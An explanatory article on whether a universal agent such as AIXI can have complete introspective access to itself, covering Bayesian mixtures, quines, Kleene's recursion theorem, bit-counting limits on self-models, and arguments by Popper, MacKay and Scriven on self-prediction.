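# Can a universal agent have complete introspective access to its own internal state, and what happens if it does?

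## What is a universal agent, and what would complete access to itself mean?

A universal agent is an idealised, mathematically defined decision-maker that learns and acts well in every environment of a very wide class. The class usually includes every environment that a computer program could generate. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI needs unlimited computation, so nobody can run it, and researchers treat it as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), compares the theory of universal agents to thermodynamics, which does not provide a design for a combustion engine.

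AIXI's definition covers what the agent can learn about its surroundings but not what it can learn about itself.

### Programs, percepts and policies

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer. Its head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program, which is given as a string of bits on its input tape. A function is computable if some program calculates it. No program can answer certain well-defined questions. The classic example is whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

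In Hutter's framework, the agent sends out an action in each cycle and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. The reward is a number and can be sparse, such as +1 or −1 at the end of a chess game and 0 at all other times. The actions and percepts so far make up the history.

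A policy is the rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, for every history. An environment is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given a history and a new action. The value of a policy in an environment is the total reward the agent can expect from following it. This total could be infinite if the agent runs forever, so recent papers discount future rewards. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, multiply a reward *k* steps away by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and then scale the total to stay between 0 and 1.

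AIXI does not know which environment it faces. It starts from a hypothesis class, a collection of candidate environments that each have some prior probability, and it predicts by averaging over them. This average is the Bayesian mixture, $\xi$. Writing $h$ for the history, $a$ for the new action, $e$ for the percept and $w$ for the weight of a candidate $\nu$, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the mixture and its update in essentially this form:

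$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a),\qquad w(\nu\mid h,a,e)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\xi(e\mid h,a)}$$

The second equation is Bayes' rule. A candidate gains weight when it assigned the observed percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it assigned a lower one.

The prior weights come from Ray Solomonoff, who developed a general theory of prediction in the 1960s. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes his prior as the distribution of outputs from a universal Turing machine fed random coin flips. A given program of $\ell$ bits has probability $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. A string is simple in this sense if a short program produces it, as with the string of a million ones in Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). The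 shortest description of a random string spells it out bit by bit.

The agent's learning depends on a condition that game theorists call the grain of truth. This means that the process generating the agent's experience must have positive prior probability in the hypothesis class, however small. If it does, a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the mixture's predictions converge, with probability one, to the true probabilities along the path the agent actually takes. This holds even if the environment keeps changing. The total prediction error is also bounded in proportion to the logarithm of one over the true environment's prior weight, so the agent makes few mistakes in a simple world. MIRI warns that without a grain of truth, beliefs may oscillate forever and probabilities may be badly calibrated.

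A grain of truth is hard for an agent to secure when other agents in its environment are forming beliefs about it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to Kalai and Lehrer, who asked in 1993 how to find a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

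### The AIXI formula

For an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles, Hutter's definition of the action in cycle *k* fits on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal machine, and *q* is a program for it that represents one way the world might work. The last sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, would output exactly this series of observations and rewards. Since the series includes the percepts AIXI has already received, programs that contradict them are excluded. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The sums to its left average over possible future percepts, and the maxima pick the best action at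 each later step. They alternate because a good plan has to allow for the agent seeing its next percept before it chooses its next action. The outermost "arg max" returns the best action rather than the reward expected from it.

In a small example, AIXI has a box with two buttons, a lifetime of two cycles and only two candidate programs. The first program, 2 bits long, describes a box where the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. The second, 3 bits long, describes the reverse. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. If AIXI presses left first and the first program is true, it receives 1, learns which box it has and receives 1 again. If the second program is true, it receives 0 on the first press and 1 on the second. The score for left is therefore 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 1 = 5/8. The score for right is 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 2 = 1/2, so AIXI presses left. If the reward is 0, the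 first program's prediction was false, so AIXI drops it from the sum and presses right on the second cycle.

The update is smaller when the box is noisy. Suppose the good button pays three times in four and the bad one once in four, and the starting weights, scaled to sum to 1, are 2/3 for "left is good" and 1/3 for "right is good". The agent presses left once and gets nothing. The first hypothesis gave that outcome a probability of 1/4, the second gave it 3/4, and the mixture gave it 5/12. Bayes' rule moves the weights to 2/5 and 3/5. Neither hypothesis has been falsified, because *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration of such agents, defines a hypothesis as falsified only when a percept occurs to which it gave probability zero.

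According to Genewein and colleagues, no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI across all computable environments under this prior, but another agent may well do better in a single environment. *AIXIjs* mentions "dogmatic" priors under which a Bayesian agent of this kind performs badly. Kim and Lee describe another universal agent, which has no model of the environment and predicts only how much reward each action will bring.

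### Outside the world or inside it

An environment, as defined above, is a rule that takes a history and an action and yields a percept. The inputs don't include the agent's policy, program, memory or prediction of its own next action, so the environment can respond only to what AIXI does.

This makes AIXI a dualistic agent: its theory places it outside its environment, which it interacts with only through actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is simulating the player. AIXI adapts its actions to what it sees, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) notes that, as a result,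 AIXI's expected reward for a decision does not depend on how uncertain it was about making that decision, so nothing in the environment can exploit that uncertainty.

Any physical agent is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is an embedded agent, so her own decisions are part of the world she is modelling. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, is made of the same sort of parts as everything else, and can reason about and improve herself.

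Meulemans and colleagues formalize this picture by replacing the environment with a "universe", a single joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. An agent's beliefs about universes include a self-model, which predicts its own actions, and an environment model, which predicts its percepts. A self-model alone does not make an agent embedded. For example, Self-AIXI, a later relative of AIXI, predicts its own actions but keeps those predictions separate from its beliefs about the environment.

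### Hutter's question

In his 2012 survey, Hutter considers whether AIXI has each of the traits that people associate with intelligence. AIXI plans by construction, through its alternating sums and maxima, and its memory is perfect because it stores the entire history. Hutter is less sure about self-awareness, which he describes as the ability to reason about one's own thoughts. He suggests that, technically, this may only require having and using a model of oneself as well as a model of the world. The self-model would include aspects of the agent's own algorithm, "and this recursively", so it would also cover the agent's modelling of itself. He asks whether AIXI is "self-aware in this technical sense" but does not answer. The question concerns information rather than felt experience, since he treats consciousness separately and leaves it to philosophers.

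The AIXI formula does not settle whether the agent has access to its own internal state. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain. Its camera could show it its own arms or the computer in its chest, and it might learn a good deal about that computer. But the definition does not identify the computer as the thing doing the learning, and AIXI's hypotheses do not include an exact description of AIXI, because they are all computable and AIXI is not.

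Hutter also asks for less than complete access, since "aspects" of an algorithm could be very few. Complete introspective access would mean that every fact about the agent's code, state, beliefs and actions is available to its reasoning, however it obtains them. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues for restricting "introspection" to comparatively reliable access that an outsider does not have. The broader sense is more useful for a universal agent because the puzzles arise as soon as the agent has the information, whether it inspected itself or read a description of itself.

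### Five things an agent might know about itself

"Everything about itself" covers several kinds of fact, and an agent could know some of them without knowing the rest. A small agent for the noisy two-button box shows the differences. Its program is a dozen lines long, and it stores one number, *p*, its probability that left is the good button. After each press it updates *p* by Bayes' rule, then presses left if *p* is above one half and right otherwise. It has just pressed left and received nothing, so *p* has fallen from 2/3 to 2/5.

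Its code is those dozen lines, a finite text that stays the same while the agent runs. A program can refer to its own source through a technique called quining, which Demski and Garrabrant use in an example where an agent and its universe refer to each other's code. A reader who has all twelve lines may still have to run them to find out what they do, even though a finite, fixed text seems like the easiest thing to know. No program computes AIXI, but its formula is still a finite description.

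The present running state is everything in memory at one instant, including *p*, the last percept, the line being executed, and any unfinished arithmetic. Unlike the code, it changes as the agent runs. If the agent records the contents of its memory, the record takes up memory too, so it is not obvious whether the record should describe the state before or after it was written.

In the small agent, access to the state includes access to the beliefs, because the belief that left is good with probability 2/5 is stored in a single memory cell. AIXI's beliefs are weights on infinitely many programs, which the history and the prior determine but no finite calculation can produce exactly. In an ordinary machine, too, a belief can follow from what the machine has stored before the machine has worked it out. The classical Bayesian picture leaves out this gap by assuming what MIRI calls logical omniscience,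 under which an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs. An agent may also lack beliefs about its beliefs. The small agent stores 2/5, but no line of its code assigns a probability to the statement "my *p* is 2/5".

Anyone who knows the rule and the value of *p* can predict that the agent will press right next. An observer without the code might guess this from a log of past presses, so predicting the action does not require the other kinds of knowledge. It differs from them because the agent would have to make the forecast before it acts, using the same program that is about to choose. If that program consults the forecast when choosing, the forecast becomes one of the causes of the action. An outside observer who does not share the forecast with the agent avoids this problem.

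The agent's own reliability, meaning whether its conclusions tend to be true, is a fact about how the agent relates to its environment, not about its internal state. Suppose the box follows neither hypothesis and pays on every second press, whichever button the agent uses. The agent then has no grain of truth, and *p* keeps rising and falling as though it measured something. The agent could know its code, its memory, the exact value of *p* and its next press without discovering the fault, because the fault lies in the mismatch between its hypotheses and the box. An agent that reasons by proof faces a similar problem. It may want to know that whatever it proves is true, and a theorem of the logician Martin Löb bears directly on whether it can.

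## Can an agent hold a complete description of its own code and state?

An agent's code and running state seem like the easiest things about itself for it to describe, because both are already strings of symbols inside the machine. The standard objection is that a complete description would never end. The description is part of the agent, so it would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on.

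### A map of England on English ground

The philosopher Josiah Royce gave the best-known illustration of this regress in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899). He imagined someone levelling a patch of ground in England and drawing on it a perfect map of England, down to the smallest marking. Because the map is now part of England's surface, it must include a smaller map of itself, which must include a still smaller one, and so on. If any of these maps had no further map on it, the original would not be perfect.

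At a scale of one to a thousand, a map of a country about 600 km long is about 600 m long. The map on that map is 60 cm long, and the map on that one is 0.6 mm long. The fifth map would be about as wide as a few atoms, too small to draw in ink.

Royce granted that nobody could build the full series, but he did not think the idea contradicted itself. He relied on the mathematician Richard Dedekind, who defined an infinite system as one whose elements can be paired one to one with only some of those same elements, which is impossible in a finite system. The whole numbers are infinite in this sense because 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on, and the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers. Dedekind's own example was the thoughts he could have. Each thought *s* pairs with the thought that *s* can be an object of thought, and those second thoughts are only some of the thoughts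 he could have.

The regress therefore requires endless structure, which an infinite agent can have. A finite agent cannot contain a self-model that copies it part by part, as a map does, but a description can represent the agent without copying it this way.

### A program that prints itself

A program cannot print its own text in the obvious way, by putting the text in quotation marks after a print command. In Python, `print('hello')` prints hello. The command, brackets and quotation marks take up nine characters that do not appear in the output, so a program of this form prints something nine characters shorter than itself. Pasting the whole program between the quotation marks makes a longer program with the same problem, as in Royce's regress.

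The way out is to use one piece of text twice. It works in English:

> Write out the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction ends up with the instruction itself on the page. The quoted phrase contains no copy of the whole sentence, only a recipe for making the sentence out of the phrase. The same trick in Python takes one line:

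```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The line first stores a 21-character string under the name `c`. This string is a template for the whole program, with a gap, `%r`, for the string itself. The final command, `print(c % c)`, fills the gap with a quoted copy of the string and prints the result, which is the complete 41-character program. (Inside a template, Python uses `%%` for a single percent sign.) The program stores only a 21-character description of itself and builds the full one when it runs.

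Programmers call this a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. A program built this way can also compute with its own text. If the closing command becomes `print(len(c % c))`, with the matching change inside the string, the program prints its own length, 51 characters.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

None of this depends on Python. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program for any task can obtain and use its own text. Fenner (2024) states the theorem for Turing machines in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*. For any machine *A*, there is a machine *R* that behaves on every input *w* as *A* would if given both *R*'s description and *w*. *A* represents the task, which can be anything a program could do with a program's text and some further input.

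The proof is the template trick in algebra. Write $\{e\}(x)$ for the output of program number $e$ on input $x$. Kleene used a function $S$ that takes a program expecting two inputs and fixes the first of them, so that $\{S(e,y)\}(x)=\{e\}(y,x)$. Let $f(z,x)$ be the task, with $z$ as the slot for the program's own number. Choose $e$ to be a program that computes $f(S(t,t),x)$ from the inputs $t$ and $x$, and set $z=S(e,e)$. Then

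$$\{z\}(x)=\{S(e,e)\}(x)=\{e\}(e,x)=f(S(e,e),x)=f(z,x)$$

so program $z$ performs the task on its own number. Kleene needed two lines for the statement and proof together, according to Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*. When students asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he told them, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with the property of $S$. Moschovakis also passes on the logician Leo Harrington's summary of the theorem: "You need a number z̃? You got it!"

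One of Fenner's examples is a machine that accepts its own description and rejects every other string. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the theorem lets programs obtain their own code even if neither the language nor the operating system has a feature for it. An agent could then check its code for errors or test whether another program is a copy.

Fenner points out that no machine starts with its own description on its tape, so *R* has to compute it during the first part of its run. The description also has to be stored somewhere. In *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case pictures a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror, reads its own program in the reflection and copies it onto a nearby board. Because the board is outside the robot, the robot does not need to contain a copy of the copy.

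Even with its complete text, a program cannot in general work out whether a shorter program would do the same job. Fenner's proof uses the recursion theorem. Suppose some procedure could list infinitely many programs, each guaranteed to be the shortest for its job. A program *R* could go through the list until it reached one longer than *R*'s own text, and then do whatever that program does. *R* would be a shorter program for the same job, so no such procedure can exist.

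The theorem applies to programs, so it covers every computable approximation of AIXI but not AIXI itself, which is incomputable. The regress therefore does not prevent a computable agent from obtaining its own code.

### Counting the states of a memory

An agent's running state is harder to describe than its code. A quine recovers the lines of a program but not the current values of its variables. For example, the small agent with the noisy two-button box has the same twelve lines whether its *p* is 2/3 or 2/5.

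A machine with eight bits of memory has 2⁸ = 256 possible states. If *k* of those bits form a self-model and the rest hold beliefs about the world, the self-model can take 2ᵏ different forms. With *k* = 3 there are eight forms, so each must stand for 32 states on average, and the self-model can't distinguish between states that share a form. A separate form for every state requires *k* = 8, which leaves no bits for beliefs about the world. More memory doesn't help, since a billion-bit machine needs a billion-bit self-model.

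Demski and Garrabrant make the same point: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A reader of their essay objected that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves. Another replied that real computers have finite memory, and that containing such a copy requires an infinite set, in which a part can have as many elements as the whole. Dedekind had already used this property to distinguish infinite sets from finite ones.

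An infinite tape can hold a complete copy of itself. If its cells are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and cell 2*n* always repeats cell *n*, then the even cells are a perfect copy of the entire tape, themselves included, and the odd cells remain free for facts about the world. For example, if cells 1, 3, 5 and 7 hold 1, 0, 1, 1, then the first eight cells read 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The even cells among them read 1, 1, 0, 1, which matches the first four cells of the tape. But changing the value in cell 1 requires changing cells 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on without end, so a machine that writes one cell at a time never finishes updating the copy, even with unlimited memory.

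The counting argument rules out holding a separate model of the whole state all at once, but it does not prevent an agent from looking up any single cell when its reasoning requires it. The small agent, for example, can use *p* without a second copy of it. If introspective access means that each fact can be looked up when needed, a finite machine can have a great deal of it, although the lookup uses some working space and changes its contents.

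### What it costs to get around the count

A deterministic agent could store its code and inputs instead of a self-model, and rerun the code to recover its state when needed. The small agent's *p* after 1,000 presses can be computed from its twelve lines of code and a record of the 1,000 outcomes. The record takes one bit per press, since the code determines which button the agent pressed each time. An eight-bit memory would be full after eight presses. An agent that made random choices would also have to record them.

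Recomputing also takes time. If the agent reconstructs its state at every press by rerunning all the earlier ones, 1,000 presses take about half a million steps. If those reruns leave traces in memory, a faithful reconstruction has to repeat them too, which that figure leaves out. Each press then takes one step more than all the previous presses combined, so the number of steps doubles with each press, and the twentieth alone takes 524,288. The agent can avoid this by wiping its workspace after each rerun, but then its reconstructions never include the state it is in while reconstructing.

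The physicist Karl Svozil discusses a literary version of this problem in *Physical Unknowables*. Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, takes far longer to write about his life than to live it, so his autobiography falls further behind with every volume. Svozil relates the story to David Wolpert's 2001 result that no computer in the universe can process information as fast as the universe does.

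An agent could keep an earlier snapshot of its state instead of a current description. With 16 bits of memory, it can work in eight and copy them into the other eight from time to time. The snapshot describes only the working half, and it is out of date as soon as anything there changes. Suppose the small agent took its snapshot just before the unrewarded press. The snapshot shows *p* = 2/3, which suggests another press on the left, but the current value is 2/5 and the agent is about to press right. The agent would still need the old value to explain why it pressed left last time.

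The most interesting way around the count relies on the machine reaching only some of its possible states. Suppose the eight-bit machine always keeps its last four bits equal to its first four. Only 16 of the 256 states occur, and the last four bits identify the current one. They also describe themselves, provided the code includes the rule that the two halves match. The last four bits are therefore a complete, up-to-date self-model, and the first four are free to represent the world.

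The scheme reduces the number of situations the memory can distinguish from 256 to 16. The self-model is also briefly wrong during each update, after the machine has rewritten one half of the memory but not the other. If a fault flips a single bit, the memory enters one of the 240 states that the scheme does not describe.

Few memories are this regular unless someone designs them to be. In any fixed description language, fewer than one string in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. An agent that records observations of a noisy world will accumulate strings that can't be compressed.

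### Learning about oneself by observation

A quine has its code because someone built the code in. An agent that had to discover its own workings by examining itself would face further obstacles. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) gives one result against complete self-description and one in favour of it.

The negative result assumes that a system cannot measure a property of itself without changing it. The disturbance turns an outcome $o$ into $\delta(o)$, which always differs from $o$. For each $m$ on a list of every measurement the system can perform, let $g(m,m)$ be the outcome of applying $m$ to itself. The proof then defines a new measurement, $u(m)=\delta(g(m,m))$. If $u$ were on the list under the name $h$, then $g(h,h)$ would have to equal $\delta(g(h,h))$, which the assumption forbids. For example, if three measurements give 0, 1 and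 1 when applied to themselves and the disturbance swaps 0 and 1, then $u$ gives 1, 0 and 0. It differs from each of the three at the point where that measurement is applied to itself. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that constructs an object that differs from every item on a list.

The argument depends on measurement disturbing the system. Svozil concedes that in classical physics an observer could make the disturbance as small as desired, for instance by coupling a very light pendulum to a very heavy one and using the light one as the instrument. In quantum mechanics the disturbance has a minimum size, because any measurement exchanges at least one quantum. An ordinary digital memory behaves classically in this respect, since reading a bit leaves it unchanged. Any disturbance comes from writing the reading into memory. In the machine with matching halves, that location already holds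 the right value, so nothing changes and the argument doesn't apply.

Svozil shows that any deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete description of itself. He uses Kleene's theorem to derive a program number $n_0$ with $\{n_0\}(x)=n_0$ for every input $x$. The program is again a quine. This does not conflict with the negative result, because a program's number stays fixed while the program runs, whereas a physical state changes. Svozil warns that a system with a complete description of itself still cannot foresee everything it will do, and that no general method recovers a system's rules from its behaviour.

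*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) makes a much broader claim. Its theorem concerns a finite physical system in a finite environment and assumes that the two are separable, meaning that they are not entangled and each has a definite state of its own. They interact only through a boundary that carries far fewer bits than either contains. To interpret those bits, the system needs a standard of comparison, just as measuring length requires a metre stick. Physicists call a physical standard of this kind a quantum reference frame. In the theorem, it serves as a measuring instrument inside the system.

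According to the theorem, a system cannot use such an instrument to determine the instrument's size, how much of the boundary it reads, or its complete input-output behaviour. The system can't determine these things for its other instruments either, and one component of a system can't determine them for another. The proof is based on counting bits. An instrument that reads *m* bits of the boundary needs more than *m* binary parts to read them, as long as *m* is appreciably greater than one, so it never reads enough bits to count its own parts.

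This proof is related to the eight-bit argument, but it works only if "determine" means that the instrument has to find the number of its parts by inspecting them. An instrument with a thousand parts could easily store that number if somebody supplied it, since ten bits are enough to write down any number up to 1,023. Fields and colleagues accept that systems can have models of themselves, but they rule out building a complete self-model from observations or testing one against observations. They also infer that extra layers of self-monitoring cannot complete the model, since each layer is another component with the same limits.

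They support this with two older theorems. Edward Moore showed that no finite series of experiments on a black box can establish what function it computes, and Fields and colleagues treat a system that studies itself as an experimenter with such a box. Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding what an arbitrary program does, even given the program's text. But Rice's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, and a large enough outside computer could work out the behaviour of a finite machine by going through all its states. The theorem also doesn't prevent us from deciding what particular programs do. For example, anyone can verify what the 41-character quine prints.

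One of their applications is less convincing. A switch outside a neural network decides whether the network is learning or only processing inputs. They argue that the network cannot represent which mode it is in, even if the switch sends it a signal, because the signal stays constant throughout each mode. But a network that kept some memory from one mode to the next could compare the signal's values in the two modes.

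As stated, the theorem assumes a finite system, so it does not apply to idealised agents with unlimited memory. Its proof fails for them because a part of an infinite system can be as large as the whole. AIXI also has no physical boundary through which it could examine itself. The theorem's bit-counting argument does not apply to a computable agent with an endless tape either, but Rice's theorem does. The finite-system theorem does apply to any physical machine that approximates a universal agent. It limits what the machine can learn by measuring itself, but not what a builder can write into its code in advance.

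Svozil's diagonal argument does not rely on counting bits, so it can apply even to an agent with unlimited memory. It applies wherever a self-description changes what it describes. For example, an agent's forecast of its own next action may change that action.

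## Can an agent predict its own next action?

Suppose a programmer gives the small agent with the two-button box a routine that forecasts its next press. The routine can read all of the agent's code and memory, and it stores its forecast as either left or right. The last line of the program then reads the forecast and presses the other button, so the forecast is always false.

A more sophisticated routine would also fail. The forecast *f* and the action *a* are each either 0 or 1. The last line sets *a* = 1 − *f*, but a correct forecast requires *f* = *a*, so *f* would have to equal 1 − *f*, which is impossible for either value.

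Kleene's recursion theorem makes this a general result. Let *P* be any forecasting program that takes a program's text and a history *h* and always returns 0 or 1. By the theorem, some agent *D* can obtain its own text *d*, run *P* on it and do the opposite:

$$D(h)=1-P(d,h)$$

*P* is therefore wrong about *D* after every history. A programmer could write a new forecaster, *P′*, that reverses *P*'s answer whenever it receives the text of *D*, and *P′* would always be right about *D*. But by the same theorem, there is another agent, *D′*, that consults *P′* and does the opposite of what it predicts. So every forecaster is wrong about some agent, but the theorem doesn't show that any single agent is one that every forecaster gets wrong.

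### Contradiction, undecidability and time

*D* cannot contain a correct forecast of its own action because any forecast it consults becomes false. Extra speed or memory would not help, since the obstacle is a logical contradiction. An outside observer can still predict *D*'s next press correctly by reading the stored forecast, provided the observer does not tell *D* the prediction.

Undecidability is a different obstacle, which arises when a forecaster has to work for every program, including programs that may never finish. Svozil gives the standard proof that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that applies the checker to any text it receives, runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Given its own text, this program would stop exactly when it runs forever, so the checker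 cannot exist. In the case of *D*, the forecaster exists but gives a wrong answer.

An agent that searches for a proof before pressing a button might search forever, and no general method identifies all the agents that will. Waiting doesn't settle the question either, because the longest time an *n*-bit program can run before stopping grows faster than any computable function of *n*. But if the agent must press a button within 1,000 steps, a forecaster can run a copy for 1,000 steps and see what it does. Such a deadline doesn't remove the contradiction, since *D* can consult a fast forecaster and still do the opposite of what it predicts before the deadline.

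The third obstacle is time. Suppose an agent will do whatever it forecasts, and it makes its forecast by simulating itself from the beginning, step by step. The simulated agent also starts a simulation, and so on. If the agent takes *T* steps in total, the simulation takes at least *T* steps, and acting takes at least one more. Then *T* ≥ *T* + 1, which no finite number satisfies, so the agent never acts. This short proof settles what the agent does, so undecidability isn't the problem, and the agent isn't trying to defy its forecast. It fails because it forecasts by simulating its whole run.

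The philosopher Karl Popper raised the problem of self-prediction in 1950, in two papers on indeterminism in classical and quantum physics. He argued that a machine could not predict everything about its own future even in a world without quantum chance. According to Svozil, Popper discussed Tristram Shandy, whose autobiography falls further behind his life as he writes it. The example illustrates how time limits self-prediction. Izolda Takács traces Popper's argument to Kurt Gödel, whose incompleteness theorems use the same kind of self-reference as the halting proof.

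Limits on computing a decision in advance are a different obstacle from an agent's ability to act against a prediction. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) discusses the physicist Seth Lloyd's argument about why we think we are free. Lloyd holds that we cannot always know whether we will reach a decision, because of the halting problem, and that we generally can't learn what we will decide with less work than it takes to simulate the deliberation. Ismael replies that these computational limits are irrelevant, because an agent that could simulate its decision could use the result to decide otherwise. That is true of an agent inclined to decide otherwise, but Lloyd's limits are the relevant obstacle for an agent with no such inclination.

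### Forecasts that come true

An agent with two buttons can respond to its own forecast in only four ways: always press the first button, always press the second, press the one it forecast, or press the one it didn't. Only the last makes a correct forecast impossible.

| Action if the forecast is left | Action if the forecast is right | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left |
| Right | Right | Right |
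| Left | Right | Left or right |
| Right | Left | None |

The original small agent ignores forecasts, so when its *p* is 2/5 it presses right whatever anyone predicts, as in the second row. It can predict itself by applying its decision rule to *p*, storing the answer "right", then applying the rule again to choose. It finishes in time because it only runs the rule twice and never simulates its own forecasting.

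An agent whose choice does depend on the forecast can use a similar method. It runs its decision rule once with "left" as the forecast and once with "right", and stores a forecast that matches the resulting choice. If neither matches, the agent is in the last row, where no forecast can be correct. With more buttons, most ways of responding to a forecast still allow a correct one. Three buttons give 27 ways to respond, of which 8 rule out a correct forecast. As the number of buttons grows, that share approaches about 37 per cent.

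An agent can predict itself correctly in all of the first three rows, so Takács's statement that this is "objectively impossible" is too strong as a claim about every agent.

In the third row, either forecast comes true if the agent adopts it. Ismael gives the example of asking a machine what answer it is about to display. Any answer it displays is correct. The evidence doesn't favour any particular answer, so the machine can pick the one whose effects it prefers. Ismael thinks humans similarly settle what they will decide by deciding it, so an agent's certainty about its own act need not come from evidence.

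The British brain scientist Donald MacKay had examined the same dependence between belief and action in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). He imagined an observer who uses a complete description of someone's brain to work out what that person will choose. The calculation assumes that the person has not heard the prediction. If the person came to believe it, the brain would change and the calculation would no longer apply. The observer could look for a prediction that would hold even if the person believed it. But that prediction might be true only if the person believed it, so the person could reject it without being mistaken. MacKay concluded that until people make up their minds, there is no prediction of their choice that they would be both right to believe and wrong to reject.

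His argument works for the third row of the table, where the forecast depends on being believed, and for the fourth, where belief makes it false. It is weaker for the first two, because a change in the brain need not change the choice. If the agent will press right whether or not it believes the forecast, it would be wrong to reject "right".

### Predicting someone who wants to be unpredictable

So far the agent has been able to read its forecast. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argues that the forecast could fail even if the predictor kept it secret. He describes a "contrapredictive" person, who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between the options. This person knows what information the predictor has and can work out what follows from it before choosing.

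If this information implies that the person will choose option *m*, the person can draw the same conclusion and will then choose something else, making the prediction false. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

A person who can't reproduce the prediction can still choose at random among *n* options, which leaves the predictor a one in *n* chance of being right. Working out the prediction and avoiding it reduces that chance to zero. But Scriven points out that a person with *n* options can falsify at most *n* − 1 different predictions at once. If one predictor predicts "left" and another predicts "right", someone who has to press one of two buttons will prove one of them correct.

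Scriven extends the argument to statistical predictions. If the predictor expects the person to choose from the first half of the options *r* per cent of the time, the person can do so 100 − *r* per cent of the time instead. When *r* is 50, these frequencies are the same, but the person could still falsify the prediction by choosing a different frequency.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the person can both have enough computation at once to model each other. They call this the Compatibility Premise. The predictor's model has to include the person's attempt to reproduce the prediction.

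Scriven's argument can fail if each side needs ten more steps than the other has. A predictor with 1,010 steps can then predict a person with 1,000, who would need 1,020 to reproduce the prediction and defy it. If the person has 1,020 steps, the predictor needs 1,030. At most one side can finish, and neither can if their totals differ by fewer than ten steps. So although any given predictor may fail to predict someone, each person may still be predictable by some predictor with more steps. This doesn't support Scriven's conclusion that some person is unpredictable by every predictor.

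Lewis and Richardson also consider a person with no limit on computation, who waits as long as necessary before choosing. If the person can be unlimited, so can the predictor. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true, both then calculate forever and the person never chooses. Lewis and Richardson reject endless calculation as impossible even in principle.

Their reply answers Scriven because the person in his story has to reproduce a hidden calculation. It does not help *D*, which reads the result from its own memory. In a footnote, Lewis and Richardson answer the suggestion that a predictor should work out its prediction and then reverse it. However many times the predictor reverses its answer, it has to settle on a final one, which the person then defies. The same applies to *D*'s forecasting routine.

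*D* could hold a correct forecast if its programmer stored the forecast where *D*'s decision-making code could not read it. The forecast would then not affect the action, and *D* could still defy any forecast it did read. But complete introspective access, as defined earlier, makes every fact about the agent available to its reasoning. An agent disposed to defy its forecasts therefore can't have both complete access and a correct forecast.

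### Does determinism make prediction possible?

Later philosophers replaced Scriven's stubborn person with a simple machine. Ismael describes a box that flashes a green light when its input is "red" and a red light when its input is "green". A short deterministic program can do this. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle. If the past fixes which light will flash, this intelligence should be able to predict the colour. But if it has to enter its prediction into the box, the prediction will be wrong.

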